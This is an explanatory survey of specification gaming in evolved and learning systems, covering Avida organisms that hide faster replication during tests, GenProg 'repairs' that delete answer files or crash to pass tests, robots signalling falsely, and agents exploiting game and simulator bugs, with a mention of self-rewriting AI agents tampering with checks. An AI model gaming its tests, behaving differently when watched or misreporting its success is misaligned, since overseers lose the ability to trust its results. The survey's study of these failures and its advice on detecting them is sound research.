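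Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to evolve a new kind of sensor in simulation, because the programmer must decide in advance how the environment can affect the device. The only earlier device they consider comparable is one Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which metal threads grew in a chemical solution until the device could distinguish two tones. The argument is convincing for the radio, since hardly anyone would include the office computers in a simulation of a circuit. But simulated evolution can still exploit effects the programmer did not intend, as Sims's twitching swimmers show.

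### Overcoming a disability

One way to tell an exploit from a valid discovery is to repair the fault and see whether the behavior still works. Sims's fast swimmers lose their advantage once the simulator stops creating energy, but other strange behaviors would still work after such a repair.

In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm, OSCAR-6, to a point in midair. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They watched the arm and discovered that its main motor was not working, so it could not turn directly toward distant targets. Networks had evolved that slowly turned the elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot, and repeated this until the arm reached the target. The dead motor was a bug, but the solution did not exploit any error in the simulator's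 physics. The whipping motion would still be possible with the motor repaired, though it would no longer be needed.

Two later cases used MAP-Elites, a method that searches for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. The researcher chooses features that describe how a candidate behaves and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with that behavior. The program repeatedly picks a stored candidate, mutates it and tests the result. The new candidate enters the cell that matches its behavior if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the candidate stored there. The archive of Core War programs in Digital Red Queen works the same way.

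Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the arm could grasp the box and even launch it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, MAP-Elites found movements that struck the box at just the right angle to force the fingers open and wedge the box between them, which let the arm carry it again.

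Lehman and colleagues group this case with exploited bugs, but their account does not mention any error in the physics. Whether it counts as an exploit depends on why the researchers disabled the gripper. The behavior ruins an experiment about pushing, but it is a useful discovery for someone who wants to know what a damaged arm can still do.

In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues presented a method that lets a six-legged robot recover from a broken leg or motor in less than two minutes. Before any damage occurs, the MAP-Elites algorithm builds a large collection of gaits in simulation. The damaged robot then tries promising gaits in the real world, using the results to choose the next one.

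The grid classified gaits by the fraction of time that each of the robot's six feet touched the ground. With five levels for each foot, for example, such a grid has 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. Cully's team wanted the fastest gait for every combination, but assumed that the cell in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty. The search found a gait for that cell too, and the video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

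The researchers deliberately excluded the first few tenths of a second from the measurement, to capture the steady gait and not the starting position. The time before the robot had turned over therefore did not count. The robot did walk without using its feet, so the solution is valid.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved real two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light. A well-known design steers by connecting each light sensor to the opposite wheel, but many of the evolved robots unexpectedly spun in loops that gradually carried them to the light. Evolution could find spinning easily because a wide range of connection strengths produces it, while the standard design needs a delicate balance. Spinning looked inefficient, but it was a valid solution to the task. It kept working at high speeds, coped better with differences between robots and got stuck in corners less often.

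### Robots with misleading lights

Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved groups of small robots, real and simulated, to study how communication begins. The robots scored points by finding food and avoiding poison. Large red lights marked both, and the robots could tell food from poison only from close up. Each robot also had a blue light that the others could see. Under conditions that favored helping others, robots evolved to signal where the food was, for example by lighting up once they reached it.

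In some experiments, robots adapted to treat blue light as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to shine their own blue lights at the poison. When success depends on outperforming rivals, a robot that attracts them to poison tends to leave more offspring.

Mitri's team expected robots under strong competition to keep their lights off to avoid revealing the food. Some robots lit up anyway, but then drove behind the food source, where the others could not see them. Lehman and colleagues learned about the hiding directly from the researchers, so it is less well documented than the misleading signals. The experiment was meant to find out which signals would evolve, so misleading ones were a valid result. Neither behavior exploited a faulty score or simulator.

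## Programs that defeated their tests, and what the 2018 collection proves

Sims and Krčah could see what had gone wrong by watching their creatures fall over. A problem is harder to notice when a program behaves differently during a test than afterwards, or when it damages the test itself. Researchers have seen both problems in experiments that evolved software.

### Playing dead in Avida

Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, was using Avida to study how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. An Avida organism earns extra running time by completing calculations, so it replicates faster. It can also gain an advantage by becoming robust, so that fewer mutations harm it. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to keep replication from getting faster.

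After each mutation, the system paused and ran the mutant in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the others. Lehman and colleagues write that replication rates held steady at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. The test rejected only mutants that replicated too fast, so a mutant that did not replicate at all could pass. In the normal environment, where the inputs varied, it then replicated faster than its parent.

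An earlier account in Discover (2005) differs on one detail. In that version, the organisms stopped processing the test numbers, so they would have lost the extra running time but kept the ability to copy themselves. Either response would have got them through the test.

Ofria next used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms evolved to complete the calculations only some of the time, at random.

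A small example shows why this pays. Suppose the calculations double an organism's growth, and a mutant completes them half the time. It passes a single test with probability 1/2. If it passes, its growth averages 1.5 times its parent's in every generation. Relative to the parent's line, its expected number of descendants after t generations is

1/2 × 1.5^t

This is 0.75 after one generation and 1.125 after two, so the mutant has already made good the loss. After ten generations it is about 29. Repeating the test would help less than one might expect. A mutant that had to pass ten tests in a row would succeed only once in 1,024 attempts, yet on average its descendants would make up for that within 18 generations. (The example leaves out further mutations, each of which would bring a new test.)

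Ofria finally tracked replication rates along each lineage during the run and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked because tracking over many generations reveals the average replication speed, even if an organism happens to replicate slowly in one test.

Discover also asked whether the Avida team should work in quarantine. Richard Lenski, a microbiologist who worked with Avida, answered, as Ray had for Tierra, that the organisms can exist only in their own computer language. But Ofria's organisms defeated his test without leaving Avida.

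### Repairs that passed the tests

GenProg evolves fixes for faulty programs. Its user supplies a set of tests, including at least one that the program fails because of the bug. GenProg copies, deletes and rearranges pieces of the program's existing code, and versions that pass more tests leave more offspring.

Westley Weimer, one of its creators, collected its odder repairs in a conference talk. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) compares such a system to a child who gets into the bathtub and then says nobody mentioned washing.

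| What the tests checked | What the evolved program did | Why this worked |
|---|---|---|
| The output of a sorting program is in order | Always returned an empty list | An empty list has nothing out of order |
| The output matches a file of correct answers | Deleted the file and output nothing | The comparison no longer found a difference |
| The program stays within a limit on processor time | Slept forever | A sleeping program uses no processor time |
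| The program reports success when it ends | Crashed every time | Two pieces of testing software read the crash code differently |
| A web server handles five ordinary requests and resists one attack | Removed the feature that the attack used | The five requests did not need that feature |

Lehman and colleagues describe a run in which many perfect solutions suddenly appeared, although the programs were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted all the files of correct answers, and the scoring code then gave every candidate full marks. An exploit normally takes many generations to spread from parents to offspring, but this one changed the whole population's scores at once because every candidate depended on the same files. Some AI agents that rewrite their own code have since tampered with their checks too.

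GenProg ran its candidate programs on real machines, so they could affect more than their scores. Some killed the command shell that had started them. Others used so much memory that the operating system began shutting down programs, sometimes including GenProg. Some sent the developers so many emails that Amazon, whose computers they were running on, warned the team that it looked like a spammer.

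In *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010) ran their candidates inside a virtual machine to protect the real computer, and stopped each test after eight seconds. They also left two programs out of their experiments because the testing setup could not reliably isolate runaway candidates. A virtual machine protects only what is outside it, so a candidate can still delete test files stored inside.

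Lehman and colleagues write that better scoring, or a ban on certain behavior, eventually led to properly repaired programs in all these cases. The web server example supports this, since adding a sixth test was enough to produce what Weimer calls a high-quality repair.

GenProg's creators reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in large programs. Qi, Long and colleagues checked the repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found a correct one for only 2 of the 105 defects. For 37 of the 55, no reported repair even gave the right output on GenProg's own tests. Some of those tests checked only that the program ended without reporting an error.

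Of the 110 repairs that gave the right output on the tests, 104 amounted to deleting a single piece of functionality. Qi's team built Kali, a simple system that can only remove functionality, and it correctly repaired 3 defects.

The team then corrected the tests, added new ones that exposed the bad repairs, and ran GenProg again, but it produced no repairs. Qi and colleagues suggest that GenProg's edits may have been unable to produce the correct repairs. Another possible reason is that the faulty program usually failed only one test, so the score could not distinguish candidates close to a repair from those far from one.

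GenProg's creators have defended some of the deletions. In one repair to OpenLDAP, a directory server, GenProg removed a faulty loop and so limited a label to values up to 127. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the server defines only 30 such labels, so it behaves the same in practice. The paper also argues that deleting a rarely used feature may be acceptable when it blocks a serious attack and no engineer is available. This is reasonable, but someone has to know which features the users need. Le Goues and colleagues accept that tests can never fully settle this, because some program will always pass the tests and fail at something nobody wrote down.

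### A crashed opponent and a predictable menu

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's graduate students at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output passed through an exponential function, so it could choose squares extremely far away. Evolution favored networks that did so on their first move.

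Many opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square. A program that stores every square at one byte each needs about a terabyte of memory to include a move a million squares away both horizontally and vertically. The opponents ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the game, so the network won under the tournament's rules without learning to play well.

An experiment by Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune went wrong less obviously. They were studying why neural networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. Each simulated animal had to learn, from reward and punishment, which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous. To stop evolution from building the answers into the network, the researchers changed which foods were poisonous in every generation.

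Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory inputs. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score perfectly by doing the opposite of whatever had last been right, without identifying what it was eating. The researchers had blocked one way to avoid learning but accidentally left this one open.

The remedy was to shuffle the items. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015), each animal meets four foods a day in random order, two of them poisonous. An animal that alternates between eating and not eating would choose correctly only about half the time.

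### When resisting change beats improving

Evolution can also cause problems when nothing is wrong with the score. Early researchers in genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs, found that their programs kept growing until the whole system became very slow. They called this growth bloat, and they could delete most of the added code without changing the program's behavior.

Useless code protects a program's offspring from harmful changes. Suppose each offspring receives one random change, and a program has 20 instructions that matter. With no useless code, every change affects one of those 20. If the program also carries 80 useless instructions, four changes in five have no effect. Most changes to working code are harmful, so the longer program has more offspring that work as well as it does, even though its own score is no higher. Useless code also slows later improvement,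 because it makes helpful changes rarer too.

Something similar happens when organisms can evolve their own mutation rates. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) first ran Avida at 15 fixed rates, for about 15,000 generations each. Populations adapted best at about 4.6 mutations per organism per generation. The researchers then let the rate evolve, starting well above or well below that value. In both cases it ended far too low, and populations that started too high passed through the best rate on their way down.

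To find out why, they let two otherwise identical types compete, one with the best long-term mutation rate and one that never mutated. The type that never mutated won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations, although it could never improve again. Harmful mutations immediately left the other type with fewer offspring, while helpful ones were rare and came too late.

How mutation rates evolve depends on the problem. In a 2008 study using a simplified version of Avida, Clune and colleagues controlled whether organisms had to get worse before they could get better. When organisms could improve without getting worse first, mutation rates evolved close to the best value. When they had to pass through a long stretch of poor designs, the rates fell to a small fraction of the best value. Lehman and colleagues summarize the study as showing that evolution turns mutation off entirely, which is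 a stronger claim than the experiments support.

### What 32 anecdotes can establish

Lehman and colleagues gathered their cases by writing to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions, chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and made the contributors coauthors.

Besides loopholes, exploited bugs and valid surprises, the collection has a fourth category for results that resemble biology, including Tierra's parasites and bloat. In another example, some Avida organisms doubled the length of their code, as living things sometimes do with their DNA. A mutation had added a second copying instruction to the loop that copies the code, so the loop checked for the end only after every two instructions. An organism with an odd number of instructions could miss the end and copy everything again.

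The collection is strong evidence that evolving programs do sometimes defeat their tests. One well-documented case is enough to show that a program can evolve to behave differently during a test. The cases also come from many laboratories and involve robots, circuits, games and software repair, so no single faulty program or careless team could explain them all.

Where older records exist, they support the main events but not always the details, such as what Ofria's organisms stopped doing or which temperatures Thompson's circuit tolerated. The 2010 paper that the collection cites for the deleted files does not mention them, though Weimer had described the incident publicly by 2013. These discrepancies are small, but they are a reason to check the original source before relying on a detail.

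The collection cannot show how often surprises occur. Lehman and colleagues conclude that they are common, but nobody counted the experiments that produced no surprise. If the 90 submissions came from 1,000 experiments, about 9 percent had a surprise worth reporting, but if they came from 100,000, only about 0.1 percent did. The fraction of submissions selected, 32 of 90, measures only how selective the editors were.

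The collection may overstate or understate how common surprises are. The organizers asked for surprises and picked the best ones, which makes surprises look more typical than they may be. But researchers also forget incidents, fix bugs without mentioning them, and cannot report exploits they never noticed.

Qi's study of GenProg could estimate how often the system's apparent successes were real because the team started with all 105 defects and examined the reported repairs, including the unremarkable ones. A collection of anecdotes can't provide that estimate, however large it is. The result applies only to one set of defects, and 36 of these turned out to be deliberate changes to a program rather than bugs.

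Hindsight is another difficulty. Lehman and colleagues reply that experimenters are well placed to report whether they were surprised. That is fair, but their surprise does not show whether a more careful colleague would have foreseen the problem.

Surprise also depends on what a person already knows. As a doctoral student, Carole Knibbe found that genomes in her simulations, including their non-coding parts, were shorter when mutation rates were higher. She thought this was trivial, but Laurent Duret, an experienced bioinformatician, told her it was a discovery because no model had predicted that the non-coding parts would be shorter.

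Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers about how often their experiments surprise them, and suggest measuring physiological signs of surprise while people work. A survey would be an improvement if it also asked about uneventful experiments. But surprise may be the wrong thing to measure for safety, because an exploit does the same damage whether or not somebody should have foreseen it.

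### Lessons for practitioners

Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to doubt their own scoring rules and to look for ways a candidate could exploit them, as an adversary would. For any test of a program, Weimer suggests asking whether an empty program, one that loops forever, or one that always crashes could pass. Asking about the empty program would have exposed the flaw in the sorting test before the experiment began.

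They also recommend regularly watching what evolved solutions do, and it helps if the observer knows the subject. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The results scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert who looked at them saw chaotic piles of angular rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept.

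A suspicious result can still be correct. Babak Hodjat's system once solved a signal-routing problem with what seemed to be too few rules, and the team assumed that the scoring was broken. They then tested the solution on every possible input and found no errors. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software applied them.

The organisms in Ofria's experiment behaved differently when they were being tested, so watching them only in the test would not have revealed the problem. Ofria noticed it because he was also measuring replication in the main population. It therefore helps to have a second measurement that is taken where the candidates actually run and is not used to select them.

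Researchers should also expect to repair their scoring more than once. Ofria needed three attempts. William Punch's collaborators corrected the energy model that had let carbon atoms overlap, got a result that broke a different law of physics, and then ended the collaboration. Published papers usually describe only the final, successful setup, so Lehman and colleagues warn newcomers not to expect a method to work as smoothly as the papers suggest. They call for careful supervision in uses where safety matters.

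### Krakovna's running list

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, started a public list of similar cases in 2018. She explained in her announcement, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, that she was combining several scattered lists, including one from Lehman. Her list covers evolution and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Anyone can submit an example, and Krakovna checks whether it fits.

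Her list includes only specification gaming, a narrower category than surprising behavior. Entries must be clear hacks, not just poor solutions. The Avida organism that counted its steps to the end of a food trail would not qualify, because it did what the researchers wanted.

Unlike the 2018 collection, the list can keep growing. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy that another person saved in April 2024, still invited new examples. It has 74 lines including headers, so it held at most about 70 examples. This number is no better than the 2018 collection's count as a measure of how often such behavior occurs. Some cases appear in both collections, so adding the two counts would include them twice. The list also grows when people hear about it. According to a comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a number of new submissions arrived after the list attracted attention.

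## Search without a fixed goal and agents in generated worlds, 2003–2023

Even with its loopholes closed, a score that measures the goal exactly may not help a search reach it, because the early steps toward a difficult goal often look nothing like the goal. This problem led some researchers to stop scoring progress toward a fixed goal, and later to build systems that generate their own tasks.

### Stepping stones in Avida

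Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how evolution builds something that needs many parts at once. The hardest calculation they rewarded, called EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logical instruction, and an organism has to execute it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

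The researchers also rewarded eight simpler calculations. Each reward multiplied an organism's running time, by 2 for the easiest calculations and by 32 for EQU. With all nine rewards available, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, although these populations tried an average of about 21.5 million programs each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine calculations were rewarded.

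No particular simpler calculation was essential to evolving EQU. The researchers removed the rewards for one or two simpler calculations at a time, in 36 combinations, and at least one population evolved EQU for each combination.

Some successful lineages had to become less fit before they could perform EQU. In one population, the researchers traced every mutation on the path to the final winner. EQU appeared at the 111th step. The mutation just before it had cut the organism's fitness by more than half and destroyed its ability to perform NAND, one of the easiest calculations. Only two organisms ever had the resulting program. When the researchers undid this mutation in the first organism that performed EQU, the organism lost that ability, so the mutation was necessary for EQU in that program.

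The next mutation added EQU but broke another calculation, AND. Counting only the rewards for these three calculations, the lineage lost factors of 2 for NAND and 4 for AND but gained a factor of 32 for EQU, a net fourfold increase. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. A search that discarded every candidate worse than its parent could not have followed those three paths.

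Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler calculations. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a good answer for biology, but engineers facing a new problem usually do not know which intermediate stages to reward, whereas the researchers did.

### Picbreeder and novelty search

Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist then at the University of Central Florida, met this difficulty on Picbreeder, a website his group created for breeding pictures. Visitors chose images they liked, the program produced mutated copies, and other visitors could continue from any published image. Stanley once started with a picture that resembled an alien's face. As it changed, the eyes came to look like wheels, and the picture became a car. Someone trying to breed a car would have had no reason to choose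 the face.

Lehman and colleagues mention a similar case from biology. According to a leading theory, feathers first evolved in dinosaurs to regulate temperature and only later became useful for flight.

Researchers call an objective deceptive when pursuing it leads a search away from the solution. Suppose robots in a maze score higher the closer they finish to the exit, measured in a straight line. If only a wall separates a dead end from the exit, robots that enter the dead end score well, while robots that start along the correct path, which first leads away from the exit, score badly. Selection fills the population with robots stuck in the dead end, even though only a robot that reaches the exit gets the top score.

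Stanley and Joel Lehman responded with novelty search, which ignores the goal when it selects parents. As Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, it selects candidates purely by how much their behavior differs from an archive of earlier ones. For the maze, a robot's behavior can be simply the place where it stops. The program finds the k most similar behaviors on record and averages their distances from the new one:

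novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 meters from its nearest predecessors has a novelty of 2, while one that stops in a crowded dead end, 10 centimeters from each of three others, has a novelty of 0.1. As more robots stop in the dead end, novelty there falls and the search moves on. In the harder of Lehman and Stanley's two mazes, novelty search found a way through in 39 of 40 runs, but a search that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in only 3.

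The method still needs a person to decide which differences count. Comparing stopping places works in a maze because their number is limited and one is the exit. In a task that allows many more behaviors, a search could keep finding new ones that are all useless.

Later methods, including MAP-Elites, reward both quality and variety. One of them, the Innovation Engine, evolves pictures for many different categories, using an image-recognition network to judge how well each picture fits. It tests each new picture in every category, not only its parent's. Wang and colleagues report that good pictures often descended from pictures in seemingly unrelated categories.

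### POET: evolving the problems too

Novelty search changes which candidates survive but does not change the maze. One method evolved mazes and maze-solving networks together, but it kept a new maze only if an existing network could already solve it. Wang and colleagues at Uber AI Labs later developed POET, which also accepts problems slightly beyond its agents' current abilities and then trains agents to solve them.

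POET keeps a list of up to 20 obstacle courses. Each course has its own agent, a neural network that controls a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional simulation. The first course is flat, and its network starts with random settings. A walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or using its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

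The program then repeats three operations:

1. It creates new courses. Once a walker scores 200, POET can copy its course with random changes to the gaps, stumps, steps or roughness of the ground. It tries the walker on each copy and keeps the copy only if the score is between 50 and 300. A lower score means the course is too hard for now, and a higher one means it is too easy. POET gives priority to unusual courses and removes the oldest when the list is full.
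2. It trains every walker on its own course. It tests 512 slightly altered versions of the network and moves the network's settings toward the alterations that scored well. This method is called evolution strategies.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visiting walker scores higher than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

The researchers next used the same optimizer to train new walkers directly on five difficult courses that POET had created and solved. They made five attempts at each course. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed to solve a course.

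These walkers often moved forward a little and then stopped at the first serious obstacle. A walker that stops with 18 points keeps them, while one that tries to jump and falls ends up with −82. The objective was deceptive because stopping scored better than any early, clumsy attempt at jumping.

In a fairer comparison, the researchers started a walker on flat ground and, each time it succeeded, made the course a little harder and closer to one that POET had solved. This method got the same computing budget that POET had used to reach that course. It often succeeded on the easiest group of target courses but failed on the two harder groups.

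Transfer between courses helps explain the difference. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on its knees. POET copied the walker to a new version of the course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred this upright walker back to the flat course, where further training raised its score to 349. The original kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. When the researchers switched off all transfers, POET solved none of the hardest courses.

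Wang and colleagues chose the test courses from those POET had already solved, which favors POET. The comparison shows that POET can solve courses that direct training cannot, but not that it would solve a course chosen in advance, and the researchers say it offers no such guarantee. POET could also build courses from only a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimization. Even so, Jeff Clune made automatically generated environments one part of his proposal for AI-generating algorithms, which would learn to produce general AI.

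### The Q*bert bug

Evolution strategies can also optimize a fixed objective, such as a game score. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple version from the 1970s to train neural networks to play eight Atari games. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, played one game with each, and combined the 50 best into the next network.

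In the game Q*bert, the player normally scores by hopping between platforms until the level is complete. In one of two unexpected solutions, an agent instead learned to wait until an enemy was beside it and then jump off the edge. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat the trick repeatedly. This was specification gaming, since the agent followed the game's rules and collected points without completing the level.

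The other agent finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform in what looked like a random order. The game did not move on to the next level. The platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit. The researchers had not known about this bug in the game and could not explain what triggered it.

The agent could not trigger the bug reliably. The researchers tested the same network in 30 games with slightly different starting conditions, and 22 ended with a low score, though the average was about 263,000. Two other training runs with the same settings averaged about 17,000 and 5,000, so a researcher who trained only one agent might never have seen the bug.

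An agent that finds an obscure bug in one game may miss something basic in another. In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents trained in the same way learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right, but they did not respond to the falling oxygen supply and soon died.

### Hide-and-seek

POET creates new tasks by mutating obstacle courses. Competition can also create them without mutation, because each improvement by one side gives the other a new problem. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI studied this in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) by using reinforcement learning to train simulated agents to play hide-and-seek.

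Each team had one to three players in an arena with walls, two ramps and up to nine boxes. Players could move objects or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. At each step after that, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. There was no reward for using a box or a ramp.

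Six strategies appeared one after another. The count for the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the other counts come from the research paper.

| Phase | New behavior | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Start of training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
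| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | About 458 million |

The researchers expected the fourth phase to be the last, but a fifth followed, which they call box surfing. A seeker climbed a locked ramp, stepped onto a box and grabbed it. The seeker could then move the box while standing on it, because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground and a held object moved with its holder.

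Other behaviors relied on errors in the simulated physics. Thor Benson (2019) reports in the online magazine *Inverse* that Bowen Baker's team saw agents get rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles. Packt Hub adds that seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could launch themselves upward, and that some hiders picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly.

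Baker and colleagues deducted 10 points from any agent that went too far outside the arena, which discouraged endless running. In a simpler version of the game, they also penalized agents for taking objects outside. They left box surfing in the simulator, and the hiders learned to counter it. They count box surfing as one of the six strategies but also list it among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment's design. It is reasonable to call it a simulator exploit, since a person can't drag a box across the floor while standing on it. Without box surfing and the defense against it, the experiment has four phases.

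In another version of the game, seekers earned points by eating food, and hiders had to stop them. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation time, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. To keep the hiders near the food, the researchers penalized them for coming close to the wall. When this penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders still learned to trap the seekers, staying near the center and using a long box to push them into the corner. Learning to do this took twice as much training as in the original setup and four times as much as with no penalty.

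It is less clear how much of what the agents learned would be useful elsewhere. In tests on five new tasks, such as remembering a location or arranging boxes, training in hide-and-seek gave the agents a modest advantage on three. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist outside the project, told Quanta Magazine that the work contained "no groundbreaking methods". Baker and colleagues thought there was probably no seventh strategy to find in the arena.

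One advantage of competition over searching for novelty was that nobody had to choose which details mattered for the hide-and-seek agents. For comparison, the researchers rewarded agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. These agents moved boxes a great deal when only the boxes' positions counted toward novelty, but much less when rotation, speed and other details also counted, because there were then many easier ways to find something new.

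### XLand and AdA

The hide-and-seek agents all trained on one game. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents on generated games in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), using a three-dimensional environment they called XLand.

An XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player, and the other players' behavior. A program builds the world from tiles and ramps, then places the objects and players. It builds goals by joining simple statements about the scene, such as being near a yellow sphere or not holding a cube, with "and" and "or". For example, a goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to be near the yellow one while seeing an opponent. A player gets one point for each time step its goal is true. Players know their own goals but cannot see their opponents' goals or their own reward.

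Tasks can draw on more than 10^16 usable layouts for worlds of nine by nine tiles, and their goals allow more than 10^37 two-player games. Training on randomly chosen tasks worked poorly, so the system kept changing which tasks it offered as the agents improved. Each generation of agents also started by learning from the previous one.

Raw scores are not comparable across such different tasks, because some goals are easy to satisfy for a whole game and others only for a moment. Stooke and colleagues therefore adjusted each score for what was achievable on the task and examined the full range of results, from an agent's worst tasks to its best. An average can hide complete failure on some tasks. An agent that scores 0 on a tenth of its tasks and 0.9 on the rest averages 0.81, but the zeros are visible at the bottom of the range.

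The final agent earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve. This is a weak standard, but the agent had never seen the test games before. It also played hide-and-seek and capture the flag reasonably well without having trained on them.

The unexpected behaviors Stooke and colleagues highlight are general habits, unlike the physics tricks in hide-and-seek. When the agent did not know how to reach its goal, it tried things until it recognized a rewarding state, then stopped. It sought out other players to see what they were doing, even when its goal did not involve them. If another player held an object related to its goal, the agent used a gadget to remove that player from the world for a few seconds, whatever the player was trying to do. This was useful on average, but the agent could also remove a player who was helping.

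In 2023 DeepMind followed this with AdA (Adaptive Agent), which trained in an expanded XLand where objects could turn into other objects when they touched. Some of these rules were hidden, but the agent got several attempts at each task and could remember earlier ones, so it could work out the rules by experimenting. The researchers measured how much its score rose from one attempt to the next on tasks it had not trained on. AdA improved about as quickly as people did on a set of hand-designed tasks. It combined objects to test possible rules and then used what it found, although nobody had programmed it to experiment this way.

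### Generated worlds in 2026

People had to program the physics and supply the objects for XLand and AdA, but neural networks can now generate the worlds too. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person or an agent can move through. It predicts each new image from the earlier ones and the latest action. DeepMind has used these scenes to test SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in video games. In February 2026 the driverless-car company Waymo described a version of Genie 3 that simulates rare driving situations.

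Worlds generated by a neural network have no separate physics code that an engineer can correct. When hide-and-seek agents pushed ramps through the walls, the researchers could look for the error in the collision rules. If an agent found the same trick in a generated world, researchers would probably have to retrain the network or penalize the behavior.

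## The argument that open-ended systems are harder to control, 2019–2026

In 2019, Jeff Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would generate environments and also learn to design neural networks and the rules by which those networks learn. Clune thought this might reach general AI sooner than building it by hand, but warned in the same essay that it might also be more dangerous. Other researchers have since tried to state the danger more exactly, with definitions and formulas.

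### Clune's warnings

One of Clune's main concerns was that success might come suddenly. A system that had done little of interest might succeed with the same amount of computing once a researcher added a missing ingredient, and the researcher might learn only afterwards that the ingredient was crucial. Clune thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress first, but did not rule out a large jump.

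Single abilities appear abruptly in digital evolution. In Lenski's Avida experiment, a single mutation completed the ability to perform EQU. This is weak evidence about general intelligence because EQU is only one calculation and the researchers were rewarding programs for performing it.

Clune also expected people to have less control over the values of an AI produced this way. A researcher who copied the fierce competition of natural evolution might get an AI with human vices such as violence, hatred and deception, because those traits help an agent win. The researcher might not notice that the incentives favored these traits, or might accept the risk if competition seemed the fastest way to produce AI. Mitri's robots, with their misleading lights, support the point about deception on a very small scale.

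Another worry was that an AI-generating algorithm would probably produce one very large black box, whereas people who build a system piece by piece usually know something about what each piece does. Clune conceded that ordinary neural networks are already so hard to understand that the difference might not matter.

The last warning was about the simulated agents. Animals suffered enormously during the evolution that led to human intelligence, and an algorithm modeled on evolution might cause similar suffering if its agents can feel. Nobody knows whether they can, but Clune saw no good reason to rule it out, and asked whether society should ban algorithms that depend on such suffering.

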